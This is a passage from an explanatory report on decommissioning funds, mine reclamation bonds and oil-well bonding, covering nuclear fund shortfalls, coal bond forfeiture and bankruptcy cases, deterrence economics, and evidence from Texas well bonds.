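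A typical decommissioning fund held about 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds. The funds lost about 20 per cent in 2008, while the S&P 500 share index lost almost 39 per cent. The Associated Press, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NRC to send shortfall letters to 30 atomic plants*, reported that estimated dismantling costs had risen by more than $4.6 billion in two years and the funds had lost $4.4 billion.

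Owners' contributions had also fallen, from an average of $1.5 billion a year before 2003 to about $562 million in 2008. Some new owners had received fully funded trusts when they bought their plants. Others had extended their licences and spread their payments over more years, and rising share prices had allowed owners to contribute less. When share prices fell, the funds had less new money to make up for the losses.

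The NRC asked the owners for plans to correct the shortfalls and had received all of them by September 2009. The Washington Examiner also reported that 19 plants would stand idle for up to 60 years after closing, partly to let their funds grow. Waiting lets radioactivity decline and can make the work safer, but it leaves the site contaminated for longer and makes the cleanup depend on investment returns decades later.

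A similar fall today would do less damage. The funds grew from about $67 billion at the end of 2022 to $84 billion at the end of 2024, so a 20 per cent loss would return them to roughly their 2022 level. They would still hold more in total than the current minimum, although the funds for some reactors would probably fall short.

### Electricity customers as the source of the money

Most of the original contributions came from electricity customers. World Nuclear News' *Funding for decommissioning under review* reported in 2009 that US utilities set aside 0.1 to 0.2 cents for each kilowatt-hour they generated. At those rates, a reactor producing 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year would raise $7 million to $14 million a year, or $280 million to $560 million over 40 years before investment growth.

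A regulated utility can add decommissioning costs to its rates if a state commission approves. Its customers usually cannot switch to a cheaper supplier that has no reactors to decommission. GAO estimated in *Nuclear Regulation* (1999) that the industry still had to raise about $14 billion of the $30 billion total cost. The utilities had years of payments left in which to raise it.

Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and some utilities sold their reactors to companies without regulated customers. The NRC began to require financial assurance up front from these companies because they could not count on regulated rates to cover a shortfall. Their 2008 results differed markedly from those of utilities that still had regulated customers.

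| Owner | Reactors | Reactors with a shortfall | Average fall in fund since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated utility | 67 | 9 (13 per cent) | 11 per cent |
| Other company | 28 | 16 (57 per cent) | 18 per cent |
| Mixed ownership | 9 | 2 (22 per cent) | 15 per cent |

The comparison partly reflects the NRC's rules. A utility could count money it expected to collect later because it had permission to charge customers, while most other owners had to show that their existing funds and guarantees were sufficient. Some of the utilities that passed may therefore have been no richer than companies that failed.

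Electricity customers can still be paying for decommissioning after a reactor has closed. Peach Bottom Unit 1 in Pennsylvania has $178.7 million set aside for remaining work that is expected to cost $258.8 million. Its owner relies on a "non-bypassable" charge, which customers must pay whichever company supplies their electricity, and can ask for a higher charge if there is a shortfall. AI developers, like other companies in competitive markets, have no comparable group of customers to bill.

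Investment growth has supplied most of the increase in the funds for operating reactors since 2008. The funds grew by about $53 billion by the end of 2024, and contributions would have added about $9 billion over that period if they had stayed at $562 million a year. The investment growth depended on customers having paid in early. At a real return of 2 per cent, a dollar contributed in 1990 would have doubled in value by 2025.

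### Germany and the United Kingdom

German utilities recorded the future cost of decommissioning as provisions in their accounts. They did not have to put the money in separate funds and could use it in their businesses. As with a coal self-bond, the public relied on the companies to stay solvent. Their solvency became less certain after 2011, when Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022. Low wholesale electricity prices were already hurting the reactors' owners.

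In 2017 the German government took over responsibility for storing and disposing of the radioactive waste. In return, the reactor owners paid about €24 billion into a public fund, including a surcharge of about 35 per cent on the expected cost to cover the risk that the estimates were too low. Paying the surcharge ended their liability for further waste costs. If costs exceed the estimates by more than the surcharge, the fund's investments or taxpayers will have to cover the difference. The companies remained responsible for dismantling their reactors and packaging the waste, and they still carry those costs on their balance sheets.

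The United Kingdom did have a separate fund for British Energy, the company that took over its more modern nuclear stations when the government privatised them in 1996. The fund was much smaller than the eventual cost of decommissioning, because the company was supposed to keep contributing for decades. When wholesale electricity prices fell, British Energy ran short of cash and needed an emergency government loan in 2002.

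Under a rescue of British Energy completed in 2005, the Nuclear Liabilities Fund took on the cost of decommissioning the company's nuclear stations and dealing with some of their spent fuel. British Energy agreed to make fixed payments and hand over a share of its spare cash, and the government promised to cover any shortfall. The fund received about £4.4 billion for its interest in the company when the French utility EDF bought British Energy in 2009. Cost estimates kept rising, and between 2020 and 2022 the government added more than £10 billion of public money to the fund.

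## Why regulators delay collecting, and what bankruptcy does to a bond

A regulator should release a reclamation bond in stages as the operator restores the land, or collect it if the operator defaults. Hundreds of US coal mines stopped producing long ago, but regulators have neither fully released nor collected their bonds.

### Release in stages

Under federal rules, regulators release a bond in three stages. *North Dakota's Bond Release Verification Requirements* (Welch, 2021) describes a four-stage state version, which keeps more of the bond in place after grading.

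| Work the operator has finished | Federal rules | North Dakota |
|---|---|---|
| Filling, grading and drainage control | Up to 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Spreading topsoil and subsoil | No separate release | A further 20 per cent |
| Establishing vegetation | A further amount, which the regulator decides | A further amount, which the regulator decides |
| Everything, including the vegetation period | The rest | The rest |

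Once vegetation is growing, the federal regulator must still keep enough money to pay another firm to replant the land, in case the plants fail before the five- or ten-year vegetation period ends. In the Kansas example, where the bond is $1.42 million, replanting all 115 acres would cost about $140,000 at the handbook's prices and mark-ups. After the first release of $851,000, the regulator could release about $428,000 more and hold the last tenth of the bond until the period ended. Because the mine includes prime farmland, the second release would also have to wait until crop yields there matched those on similar unmined land.

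Under the release rules in the eCFR, the operator has to apply for each release but has no deadline for doing so. It must advertise in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks, write to neighbouring landowners and local authorities, and certify that it has done the reclamation work. The regulator inspects the site within 30 days, weather permitting, and decides within 60 days of the application if there is no hearing.

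### Forfeiture

If the operator will not or cannot correct a violation, or breaks the terms of its permit or bond, the regulator must begin forfeiture:

1. It writes to the operator and the surety, giving its reasons and the amount it intends to collect. It bases that amount on the estimated cost of completing the reclamation plan.
2. It tells them how they can avoid forfeiture. The operator or another company may agree to do the work on a fixed schedule, or the regulator may let the surety do it.
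3. If nobody takes up these options and any appeal fails, it collects the money and spends it on the site.

The regulator returns any money left over. In West Virginia, the bond is forfeited after the state revokes the mining permit. Before revoking it, the state issues a "show-cause order", which requires the operator to explain why it should keep the permit.

The rules leave it to the regulator to judge when an operator can no longer do the work and to decide how long to negotiate. Even after forfeiture, reclamation may not start for years. West Virginia University researchers, drawing on the state auditor's work, reported in August 2024 that the median time between forfeiture and the start of reclamation in West Virginia was 67 months. A rule change the state submitted for federal approval in 2018 deleted a requirement to start within 180 days.

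### Mines that stay in between

In an audit released on 12 November 2026, GAO counted coal permits across 25 states and four Tribes. It found 5,247, of which 56 per cent had recorded no coal production since 2000, according to ABC News' *Hundreds of mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages* (2026).

That is about 2,900 permits, but not all of them are for neglected sites. About 35 per cent of all permits were for sites being reclaimed, and some permits cover facilities that never produce coal, such as loading yards. GAO reported hundreds of long-idle, unreclaimed sites. Many are probably small. GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety* (2026) reports that Appalachia has 91 per cent of the permits but only 40 per cent of the permitted land. An Appalachian permit averages about 213 acres, compared with about 7,100 in the West.

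GAO could not determine how long reclamation usually takes because OSMRE does not collect that information. None of the agency's four performance measures records the time between a mine's last production and the end of its reclamation. GAO wanted that figure because the longer land lies unreclaimed, the more likely the operator is to go bankrupt before finishing the work. Ward (2026) reported in *Hundreds of mines stopped producing coal decades ago* that neither federal nor state regulators had forced operators to act or proposed a systematic remedy.

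OSMRE now has fewer people to press the states. Its staff fell from 408 to 265, mainly through deferred resignations, a hiring freeze and a restructuring of the Interior Department. The department had not planned which skills the agency would need, and by August 2026 it had not assessed what the remaining staff could do. OSMRE was already missing some targets. In the year to June 2024 it completed 269 of 319 planned oversight inspections in West Virginia, according to its *Annual Evaluation Report* (2024).

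A company that stops digging at a West Virginia mine can apply for inactive status and keep its permit and bond. State inspectors then visit once a quarter instead of three times. OSMRE counted 558 inactive mines among the state's 1,831 sites in 2024. The West Virginia University researchers also found 320 permits in 2020 that were listed as active but had no coal mining under way.

In the year to June 2024, the state issued 671 orders to operators that had failed to correct violations and recorded four new forfeitures. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one operator can receive dozens of orders and many eventually comply, but forfeiture was still a rare response to persistent violations. That year the state gave final release to 4,072 acres, about 1.2 per cent of the land under permit. Some of the remaining land was still in use for mining, and OSMRE cited its release figures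 as evidence that the programme was working.

OSMRE and West Virginia began a joint review of inactive mines in 2024. The state had revised its rules on inactive status in 2015, but OSMRE did not publish its final decision on those revisions in the Federal Register until December 2025.

### Why a regulator may prefer to wait

Suppose an operator is neglecting one of its ten mines, and each mine has a $5 million surety bond and needs $10 million of reclamation. If the regulator collects the neglected mine's bond, it must find another $5 million to finish the site. The surety will also demand its $5 million back from the operator, which may bankrupt the operator. If it does, the regulator will have ten mines to reclaim and be $50 million short, even if the surety can pay all ten bonds at once. If the state has a bond pool, the shortfall falls on the pool.

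Leaving the neglected mine alone costs the regulator nothing that year, and the operator may recover or sell the mine to a stronger company. Wyoming made a similar choice when it let Alpha keep mining without a valid bond. But the operator may still fail after another year in which slopes have eroded and ponds have filled, and the regulator would then have the same bonds to cover a higher reclamation cost.

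### ERP Environmental Fund

ERP Environmental Fund, which bought some of Patriot Coal's assets, took over more than 100 mining permits. Between 2015 and early 2020, West Virginia's environment department issued ERP 160 notices of violation, 118 orders for failing to correct violations and 41 show-cause orders, according to the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy, an environmental group. ERP still held more than 100 permits when it laid off its staff and abandoned its mines on 20 March 2020.

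The department went to court that month and put the cost of cleaning up ERP's sites at more than $230 million. Coal Age's *WVDEP Files Suit Against ERP Environmental Fund* reported that a single insurer, Indemnity National, had issued about $125 million in surety bonds for them. Other accounts of the court filings, including Jackson Kelly's *New Suit Claims WVDEP Failed to Inform OSM of Potential SRF Funding*, give $115 million. Even if the insurer had paid in full, West Virginia's bond pool would have had to cover at least $105 million. A year later, the part of the pool reserved for land held only about $36 million.

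The usual course would have been to revoke the permits, collect the bonds and pass the sites to the pool. The department warned the court that this would overwhelm the pool both administratively and financially, Patterson reported for West Virginia Public Broadcasting. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, quotes another filing in which the department worried that forfeiting $115 million of bonds at about the same time "could be problematic". Rank, writing for the Highlands Conservancy, thought revocation would "surely break" the insurer. The department's wording was more cautious, but it was plainly unsure it could collect on every bond at once.

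The regulator instead asked the court to appoint a special receiver, an outside manager who would take control of ERP's property and permits. Indemnity National agreed to provide $1 million for the first 90 days, less than 1 per cent of the value of its bonds. The receiver was to spend ERP's remaining resources on the reclamation that would most reduce immediate danger to the public.

The receivership gave the sites a manager and put the most dangerous ones first, which a hurried transfer to the pool might not have done. It also left most of the bond money with the insurer while cleanup was delayed. Rank objected that the receivership kept other creditors from reaching ERP's money, including environmental groups that already had court-ordered agreements with the company.

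Three environmental groups sued the department in federal court, arguing that it should have told OSMRE that failing companies could overwhelm the pool. According to Mining Connection's *Despite Dismissed Suit Against W.Va. DEP, Concerns Remain About Mine Reclamation Funding* (2021), the department gave OSMRE that notice on 30 December 2020, and the groups agreed to drop the case the next day.

The receivership was still running almost five years later. Kanawha County Circuit Court's *Order Granting Motion of Receiver Authorizing Sale of Certain Real Estate* (2024) let the receiver sell some of ERP's land in three counties. In December 2024 a county waste authority sued ERP for public nuisance. Kanawha County Circuit Court's *Order Regarding Motion of Special Receiver to Enforce Receivership Order* (2025) halted that case against ERP until the authority asked the court's permission to continue.

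The pool has not collapsed, though the department feared it would. According to OSMRE, an actuarial report from late 2023 projected that the state's reclamation funds would remain solvent on a cash basis through 2043. That supports the decision to avoid a sudden mass forfeiture. However, a fund can stay solvent on that basis while sites wait for reclamation, because it records spending only when the work is done.

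### One insurer behind most of the bonds

Indemnity National had issued 66.9 per cent of West Virginia's surety bonds, according to the West Virginia University researchers. They probably used the state auditor's 2021 figures, so the current share may differ.

The researchers put the combined value of the state's bonds and reclamation funds at $1.1 billion. The funds held roughly $190 million in 2021, which leaves about $900 million of bonds. Indemnity National's share of those bonds would be about $600 million, and ERP's bonds would then be about a fifth of what the insurer had guaranteed in the state. Five large coal companies that had gone bankrupt accounted for more than $500 million of the state's bonds.

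A limit on the size of each bond, like the Treasury's, would not have prevented this, because ERP's bonds averaged little more than $1 million per permit. The researchers suggest limiting the total that any one surety may guarantee. That would spread the risk if other insurers were willing to cover coal mines, but if they weren't, some operators might not be able to get a bond.

Concentration also weakens the regulator's bargaining position. A state can normally threaten to stop accepting bonds from an insurer that resists paying. But if that insurer backs two-thirds of the state's bonds, dropping it would mean that hundreds of mines need replacement bonds at the same time.

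### Who can collect after a bankruptcy filing

When a company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes part of an estate that the court oversees for the benefit of creditors. An automatic stay stops most creditors from suing the company or seizing its property. A regulator's ability to collect therefore depends on whose money backs the bond.

| Form of assurance | Position when the operator goes bankrupt |
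|---|---|
| Surety bond | The surety's promise is outside the estate, and the regulator can claim on it |
| Letter of credit | The bank's promise is outside the estate, and the regulator can demand payment |
| Trust fund | The money is outside the estate, except for any part the operator has a right to take back |
| Cash or securities on deposit | The operator usually keeps an interest in them, so the regulator has a secured claim and may need the court's permission to collect |
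| Parent guarantee | The regulator can claim on the parent, unless the parent is bankrupt too |
| Self-bond | The regulator has a claim against the estate, usually with no collateral behind it |

A surety that pays must seek repayment from the operator's bankruptcy estate alongside other creditors, but it may also have a claim on the operator's owner, whose assets are outside the estate. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Senator Jim Justice owed a surety more than $25 million. He had personally promised to cover the collateral and overdue premiums that his coal companies owed, according to Law360's *Sen. Justice Must Cover Coal Cos.' $25M Surety Bond Debt*.

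An insurer's obligations can still be litigated in bankruptcy court. *Judge Weighs Insurer's Mine Cleanup Fund Duty* (Zigterman, 2026) reported that a Delaware bankruptcy judge was about to decide whether an insurer was liable for failing to contribute to a mine reclamation fund.

### Orders to clean up and orders to pay

The stay has an exception for a government's "police and regulatory power". A regulator can still inspect a bankrupt company's mine, sue over violations and enforce an order to correct them. It can win a money judgment, such as a fine, but must collect it through the bankruptcy process like other creditors.

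ERP was in a state receivership rather than bankruptcy, but the court's order made the same distinction. It let state and federal agencies use their regulatory powers against ERP, except to enforce orders for payment. The waste authority could not simply proceed with its nuisance suit.

The distinction is hard to apply to reclamation because moving earth costs money. In *Penn Terra* (1984), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, allowed Pennsylvania to enforce an order requiring a bankrupt coal operator to reclaim its mines. Complying would cost the operator money, but the state wanted the work done and was not seeking payment.

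The Supreme Court reached a different result a year later in *Ohio v. Kovacs*. William Kovacs ran a company that handled hazardous waste in Ohio, and had agreed in a court settlement to clean up its site. When he didn't, the state had a receiver take over the site and his assets. Kovacs then filed for personal bankruptcy. The Court held unanimously that his duty to clean up had become a debt that bankruptcy could cancel, because Ohio had removed him from the site and could now seek only money from him.

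After *Kovacs*, a regulator takes a risk if it steps in too early. While the operator controls the mine, the regulator can order the operator to clean it up, but if a receiver or the state takes over, the regulator may have only a claim for the cost. The Court added that whoever possessed the site still had to obey Ohio's environmental laws, so a company that buys a polluted mine cannot use the seller's bankruptcy to avoid complying.

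A trustee, who manages a bankrupt company's estate, may normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the US Supreme Court limited this power. It ruled by five votes to four that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The trustee of Quanta Resources, a waste oil processor, had tried to abandon sites in New York and New Jersey that held oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals.

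The majority limited the rule to laws that address "imminent and identifiable harm". Environmental groups used the same phrase about ERP's sites in their complaint against West Virginia. A failing dam would probably qualify, but a bare hillside that may erode over the next decade is a weaker case, even though reclamation law requires the operator to replant it. A regulator that wins under *Midlantic* can keep a mine in the estate, but it still needs the estate to have money for reclamation.

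A state may get more by bargaining. A buyer of a bankrupt company's mines needs the state's approval to take over the permits, and creditors usually want a quick sale. During Alpha's bankruptcy, West Virginia objected to a sale of the company's assets and began demanding information from Alpha and its lenders, according to Mining Monthly's *Alpha reaches $US300M agreement over WV reclamation sites*.

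Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the settlement that followed was worth more than $300 million. Alpha's surety bonds stayed in place, and the company agreed to post another $100 million in bonds and $39 million in letters of credit or cash. It also agreed to spend $109 million on reclamation and water treatment over ten years. West Virginia thus obtained security it had not required before the bankruptcy, but the ten years of spending depended on Alpha staying in business.

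### Blackjewel's permits

Blackjewel filed for bankruptcy in July 2019 and shut 32 mines in four states, most of them in Kentucky. Buyers took some of its mines, including two large ones in Wyoming. In March 2021 the bankruptcy court approved a liquidation plan that let the company abandon permits that no buyer would take.

A mine's buyer must provide its own bond, and federal rules bar the regulator from releasing the old bond until it has approved the replacement. This protects the public during a sale, but a company that cannot obtain a bond cannot complete the purchase, and the permit stays with the bankrupt seller. Mines that need the most reclamation are likely to be the hardest to sell, since they require the largest bonds and may have little coal left.

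The police-power exception is of little use against a company in that position. Kentucky could order Blackjewel to grade a slope or treat polluted water, but a liquidated company has no crew and no income to pay a contractor. The state must rely on the surety bonds, and cover any costs above them with whatever public money it can find.

Peter Morgan, a Sierra Club lawyer quoted in Mining Connection, said sureties might have to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up Blackjewel's mines. Although Blackjewel had few mines in West Virginia, he expected the effects to reach the state because Indemnity National had also issued bonds for Blackjewel. ERP abandoned its mines less than nine months after Blackjewel filed for bankruptcy.

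## Whether bonds change conduct: theory and evidence

Paying for unfinished work and giving the principal a reason to finish it can call for bonds of different sizes.

### How large a bond must be

A bond that pays for completion must equal the cost of finishing the job. A bond that deters a breach must satisfy a different condition:

qB ≥ G

A principal gains G by breaking its promise and loses B if the obligee collects the bond. If the obligee has a chance q of finding the breach and collecting, the principal's expected loss from the breach is qB.

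The Kansas mine in OSMRE's handbook has a bond of $1.42 million. The company could probably reclaim the site for about $1.03 million, the direct cost after inflation, and it saves that sum by walking away. If the regulator is certain to collect the bond, the company loses $390,000 more than it saves. If the chance of collection is one in two, its expected loss is only $710,000, and walking away leaves it $320,000 better off on average. At those odds, the bond would have to be about $2.06 million to deter the company, even though $1.42 million is enough to pay for the whole reclamation.

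A bond can also be large enough to deter a violation but too small to pay for the damage. Suppose a company can save $40,000 by skipping its water tests, and the regulator has an even chance of catching it and collecting a $100,000 bond. The expected loss of $50,000 is enough to deter the company. But if it skips the tests anyway and pollution spreads, a $5 million cleanup would cost 50 times the bond.

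Delay also weakens deterrence. If the Kansas company saves its money now and the regulator collects ten years later, the $1.42 million loss has a present value of about $720,000 at a 7 per cent discount rate. Andersen (2021) argues that existing bonding rules do not properly account for the time value of money, and proposes linking bonds to production so that they are no longer a fixed cost.

Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, recommends setting the bond at the cost of the obligation, or at the "maximum realistic" cost if the cost is uncertain. A smaller bond would leave the company bearing too little of the cost of any damage it might cause, and a larger one would tie up capital for no benefit. This advice is sound if the regulator reliably collects. Otherwise, a bond equal to the cost may fail to deter, and the regulator must either demand a larger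 bond or improve its chances of collecting.

Better inspection is often the cheaper remedy, since it doesn't tie up the company's capital. *Optimal environmental policy design for mine rehabilitation*, a 2012 paper, lists less frequent monitoring among the advantages of bonds. The deterrence condition limits that advantage, because a regulator that halves its chance of finding a breach by inspecting less often needs a bond twice as large to deter the same company.

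### What a company with little money can lose

B in the condition is the principal's own loss, which may be much smaller than the bond's face value. If the Kansas company had $300,000 left when its surety paid $1.42 million, the surety could recover no more than $300,000 from it. A cash deposit of $1.42 million would deter the same company better, because the company would already have handed over the money.

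A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Such companies are common in some industries. Boyd cites an Environmental Protection Agency study of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms, 37 of which had estimated obligations greater than their net worth. A firm may even stay small or pay out its profits so that it has little to lose.

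A surety can counter this by charging risky companies more, and by screening them and requiring personal indemnities, as sureties do in construction. Boyd considers this private scrutiny a major benefit of assurance.

A company that defaults also risks losing its reputation, and perhaps its ability to get another bond. Gerard, in a study that Andersen quotes, described bonding as enforcement through "financial incentives and reputation effects". A bond smaller than G might still be enough if defaulting would end a profitable company's access to future work, but a company that is about to close has no future work to protect.

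### Bonds for harm that nobody can predict

The calculations so far assume that the regulator can estimate the cost of the harm. The economist Charles Perrings proposed a bond for activities so new that nobody can say what harm they might do. He set out the idea in a 1989 article, *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, and a closely related paper, *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*. The proposal extends the idea of a deposit on a returnable bottle. A company would pay in advance for the most harmful outcome and get its money back as that outcome became less plausible.

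The environmental authority would base the bond on its estimate of the expected loss from effects with a known history and on the largest loss it could conjecture from effects without one. It would discount future losses to their present value and review the bond regularly.

Suppose a new chemical process has expected waste damage of $2 million and might, at worst, cause $50 million of damage to groundwater, both in present value. If the authority adds the two amounts, the bond is $52 million. The authority pays 3 per cent interest on the deposit, but the company could have earned 8 per cent elsewhere, so the bond costs it $2.6 million a year. The company then pays for experiments showing that the chemical breaks down before it can reach most of the groundwater. The authority lowers its worst-case estimate to $10 million and the bond to $12 million, which reduces the annual cost to $600,000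 and saves the company $2 million a year.

This incentive is the main purpose of the bond. Perrings argues that companies do too little research into delayed harm without the bond, and worries about surprises like thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects. A company facing it would keep paying for research until another experiment cost more than it was likely to save.

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed assurance bonds as an alternative to ordinary environmental regulation, which they thought encouraged legal confrontation and suppressed innovation. Cornwell and Costanza (1994) studied the system using an interactive computer game, so they did not test how companies behave with real money at stake.

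The bond is sized to the worst case, however unlikely. Perrings defends this as suitable for a risk-averse society, and accepts that a risk-seeking society would look at the largest possible gain instead. But someone still has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to count, because including every imaginable disaster would require a bond no company could post.

Perrings concedes that if the harm would appear long after the project has ended, the authority may learn nothing from research in time to revise the bond, and could reasonably fix its value at the start. When the company does the research itself, the authority also needs some way to check that it has reported alarming results, which increase its bond, as well as reassuring ones, which reduce it.

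### The limits of larger bonds

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) identifies three obstacles to seeking more deterrence through bigger bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. It draws on research about contracts between employers and workers.

Moral hazard, where one party can gain by behaving badly at another's expense, may arise with the party holding the bond as well as the company that posted it. An authority that keeps forfeited money has a reason to find a breach where there was none or to refuse to return a deposit, and a larger bond gives it a stronger reason. An independent trustee and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, though appeals also delay collection from companies that really have defaulted.

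A company with a worthwhile project may still lack the cash to post a bond, a problem known as a **liquidity constraint**. The chemical company might have a safe process but only $20 million to deposit. A surety can cover the shortfall for an ordinary building contract, but it would have trouble pricing a $50 million loss that nobody has observed, and might ask for the full amount as collateral.

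**Legal restrictions** can stop the obligee from keeping more than its loss. Courts in common-law countries often refuse to enforce contract terms that require payments far larger than the harm from the breach. Similarly, coal law requires the regulator to return any money left over after reclamation. If the Kansas regulator held a $2.06 million bond and spent $1.42 million on the mine, it would return about $640,000. The company would lose the same amount as with a $1.42 million bond, so the larger bond would add no deterrence.

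Shogren and colleagues applied these ideas to pollution that runs off many farms, where the authority may struggle to show which farmer caused it. They also considered alternatives from labour economics, such as paying a worker more than the going wage so that the worker has something to lose without having deposited any money.

Davis and Yang (2021), in *Why don’t environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government trying to maximise its revenue may reasonably choose a bond below the full cost of reclamation. However, people living near the mine may not share the goal of maximising government revenue.

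### The Texas oil and gas bonds

For a long time there was little evidence to test these theories. Gerard (2000), in *The law and economics of reclamation bonds*, noted that few researchers had examined the rationale for bonding and even fewer had tested whether it worked. Coal mining is hard to study because federal law has required bonds since 1977, so there is no comparison group of unbonded mines.

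Texas later provided a much better test. Its oil and gas operators must plug a well with cement once it is no longer useful, to keep oil and salt water out of groundwater. If an operator disappears first, the well becomes an orphan and the state must plug it. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas required bonds from operators that had previously avoided them.

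An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), describes the bonding rules. From 1991, an operator with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and operators chose this option in 76 per cent of licence renewals between 1992 and 2001. In June 2001 the legislature extended the bond requirement to all operators, although until 2004 they could pay a much higher annual fee instead.

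An operator could post either a bond of $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells or $50,000 for 11 to 99. Most operators bought the bond from a surety. The annual premium was typically 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond, but it could exceed 10 to 15 per cent for operators with weak finances or a poor safety record. On a $25,000 bond, a safe operator might therefore pay $500 a year and a risky one $3,750, and the surety might also ask the risky operator for collateral.

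Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first registered, so an operator could not choose a later date to avoid the bond. Boomhower could compare firms that renewed just before the rule took effect with those that renewed just after. During the following year, Boomhower could also compare firms that already had bonds with those that did not yet need them.

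#### Which firms left

The requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry by about 5 to 7 percentage points. The table uses annual exit rates from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, with each year starting in March.

| Size of firm, by output | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as bonds took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
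| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| **All firms** | **9.2%** | **14.9%** | **5.5%** |

Many of these firms were tiny. A fifth of Texas operators had revenue below about $27,000 a year, in 2010 dollars, so a premium of a few thousand dollars could wipe out their profit. The largest firms left at almost the same rate as the year before. Using Louisiana operators as a comparison group, Boomhower estimated an effect of 7.5 percentage points, which makes a national shock an unlikely explanation.

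According to the 2015 version, the firms that left had broken environmental rules 42 per cent more often per well than those that stayed. About 22 per cent of the firms that left would have needed more than twice their annual revenue to plug their wells, compared with 9.5 per cent of those that stayed.

#### What happened to pollution and output

Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the bond requirement and about three a month afterwards. Adjusted for the number of leases each firm operated, the rate of orphan wells fell by 65 per cent and violations of water protection rules fell by 25 per cent. Blowouts, in which an operator loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

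These estimates are less secure than those for exits because they mostly compare the years before and after the change, and something else could have improved safety at the same time. Boomhower checked the other rules the Texas regulator introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mainly procedural. In the comparison with Louisiana, blowouts fell by a smaller but still substantial 51 per cent.

*Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. The judgment-proof problem predicts this difference, since large firms already had enough assets to lose.

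The smallest 80 per cent of firms cut their oil and gas output by about 5 per cent once they had bonds. Boomhower found that licence renewal had no clear effect on output in the years before and after the bonds took effect. Total output fell much less than the number of firms, because small firms produced little of it and other operators took over many of their leases. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, about 16 per cent of leases changed hands during the year the bonds took effect, compared with 9 per cent in adjacent years. Boomhower concludes that most of the affected production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that disappeared was expensive, and its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits.

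### Screening, care and repair

The Texas bonds could have reduced pollution by driving out careless firms (screening) or by making the remaining firms more careful. They could also have paid for plugging after a firm failed. The evidence is strongest for screening.

Screening also explains how fairly small bonds could have such a large effect. Plugging ten wells of average depth would have cost an operator about $66,000 at the state's estimate of $2 a foot, but a blanket bond put only $25,000 at risk. Even if the state were certain to collect the bond, the operator would save about $41,000 by abandoning the wells, so the bond fails the deterrence condition. But an operator must obtain the bond before renewing its licence, and it pays the premium every year whether or not it defaults. A surety can therefore exclude a risky operator without the state having to catch it breaking a rule.

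There is good but less conclusive evidence that bonds also made firms more careful. Firms that left after the requirement abandoned far fewer wells per lease, which suggests that more of them plugged their wells or passed them to another operator before leaving. The fall in violations among small firms is also consistent with greater care, but part of it must come from the worst offenders leaving. Boomhower dated the change in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, to allow for firms that improved early in the hope of lower premiums. This approach would also count any unrelated improvement in the nine months before the first bonds were due as an effect of the law.

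The same difficulty applies to construction. A lower default rate on bonded projects would not by itself show that bonds make contractors more diligent, because sureties turn away the contractors most likely to default. Owners who insist on a bond may also supervise their projects more closely. Comparing the same contractors' performance on similar bonded and unbonded jobs would be more convincing.

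Screening can also exclude responsible firms. A small operator with a good record may lack the collateral or credit history that a surety wants. Boyd cites a GAO survey of hazardous waste companies in which 44 per cent of those seeking pollution insurance between 1982 and 1991 had been refused at least once. Boyd attributes much of this to new laws that made companies liable for old pollution, and notes that the market later improved. For example, the average annual premium for insuring an underground fuel tank fell from about $1,000 in 1989 to roughly $400.

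Bonds have a much weaker record of paying for repair at oil and gas wells. According to the Pulitzer Center (2021), bonds covered only one-sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, more than a decade after the requirement that had reduced the number of orphan wells. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of the 13 states it studied, required bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. GAO found that 84 per cent of the bonds it examined for wells on federal land were probably too low to reclaim all the wells they covered.

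Companies often help set the amounts of their bonds. Boyd describes a review of 100 landfills whose operators had estimated their own closure costs. The estimates were too low at 89 of them, by a total of $450 million. Coal bonds, which regulators usually calculate for each site, have done better.

### Selling wells to weaker firms

A company can also avoid cleanup costs by selling an old well to a firm that is likely to fail. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. It found that wells earning little revenue were especially likely to be sold, and that the buyers tended to be smaller firms.

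NBER's summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that about 8 per cent of wells changed operators in a typical year. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than similar unsold wells. The gap was largest for wells sold between small firms, which were about 13 points less likely to be plugged than wells that large firms had kept.

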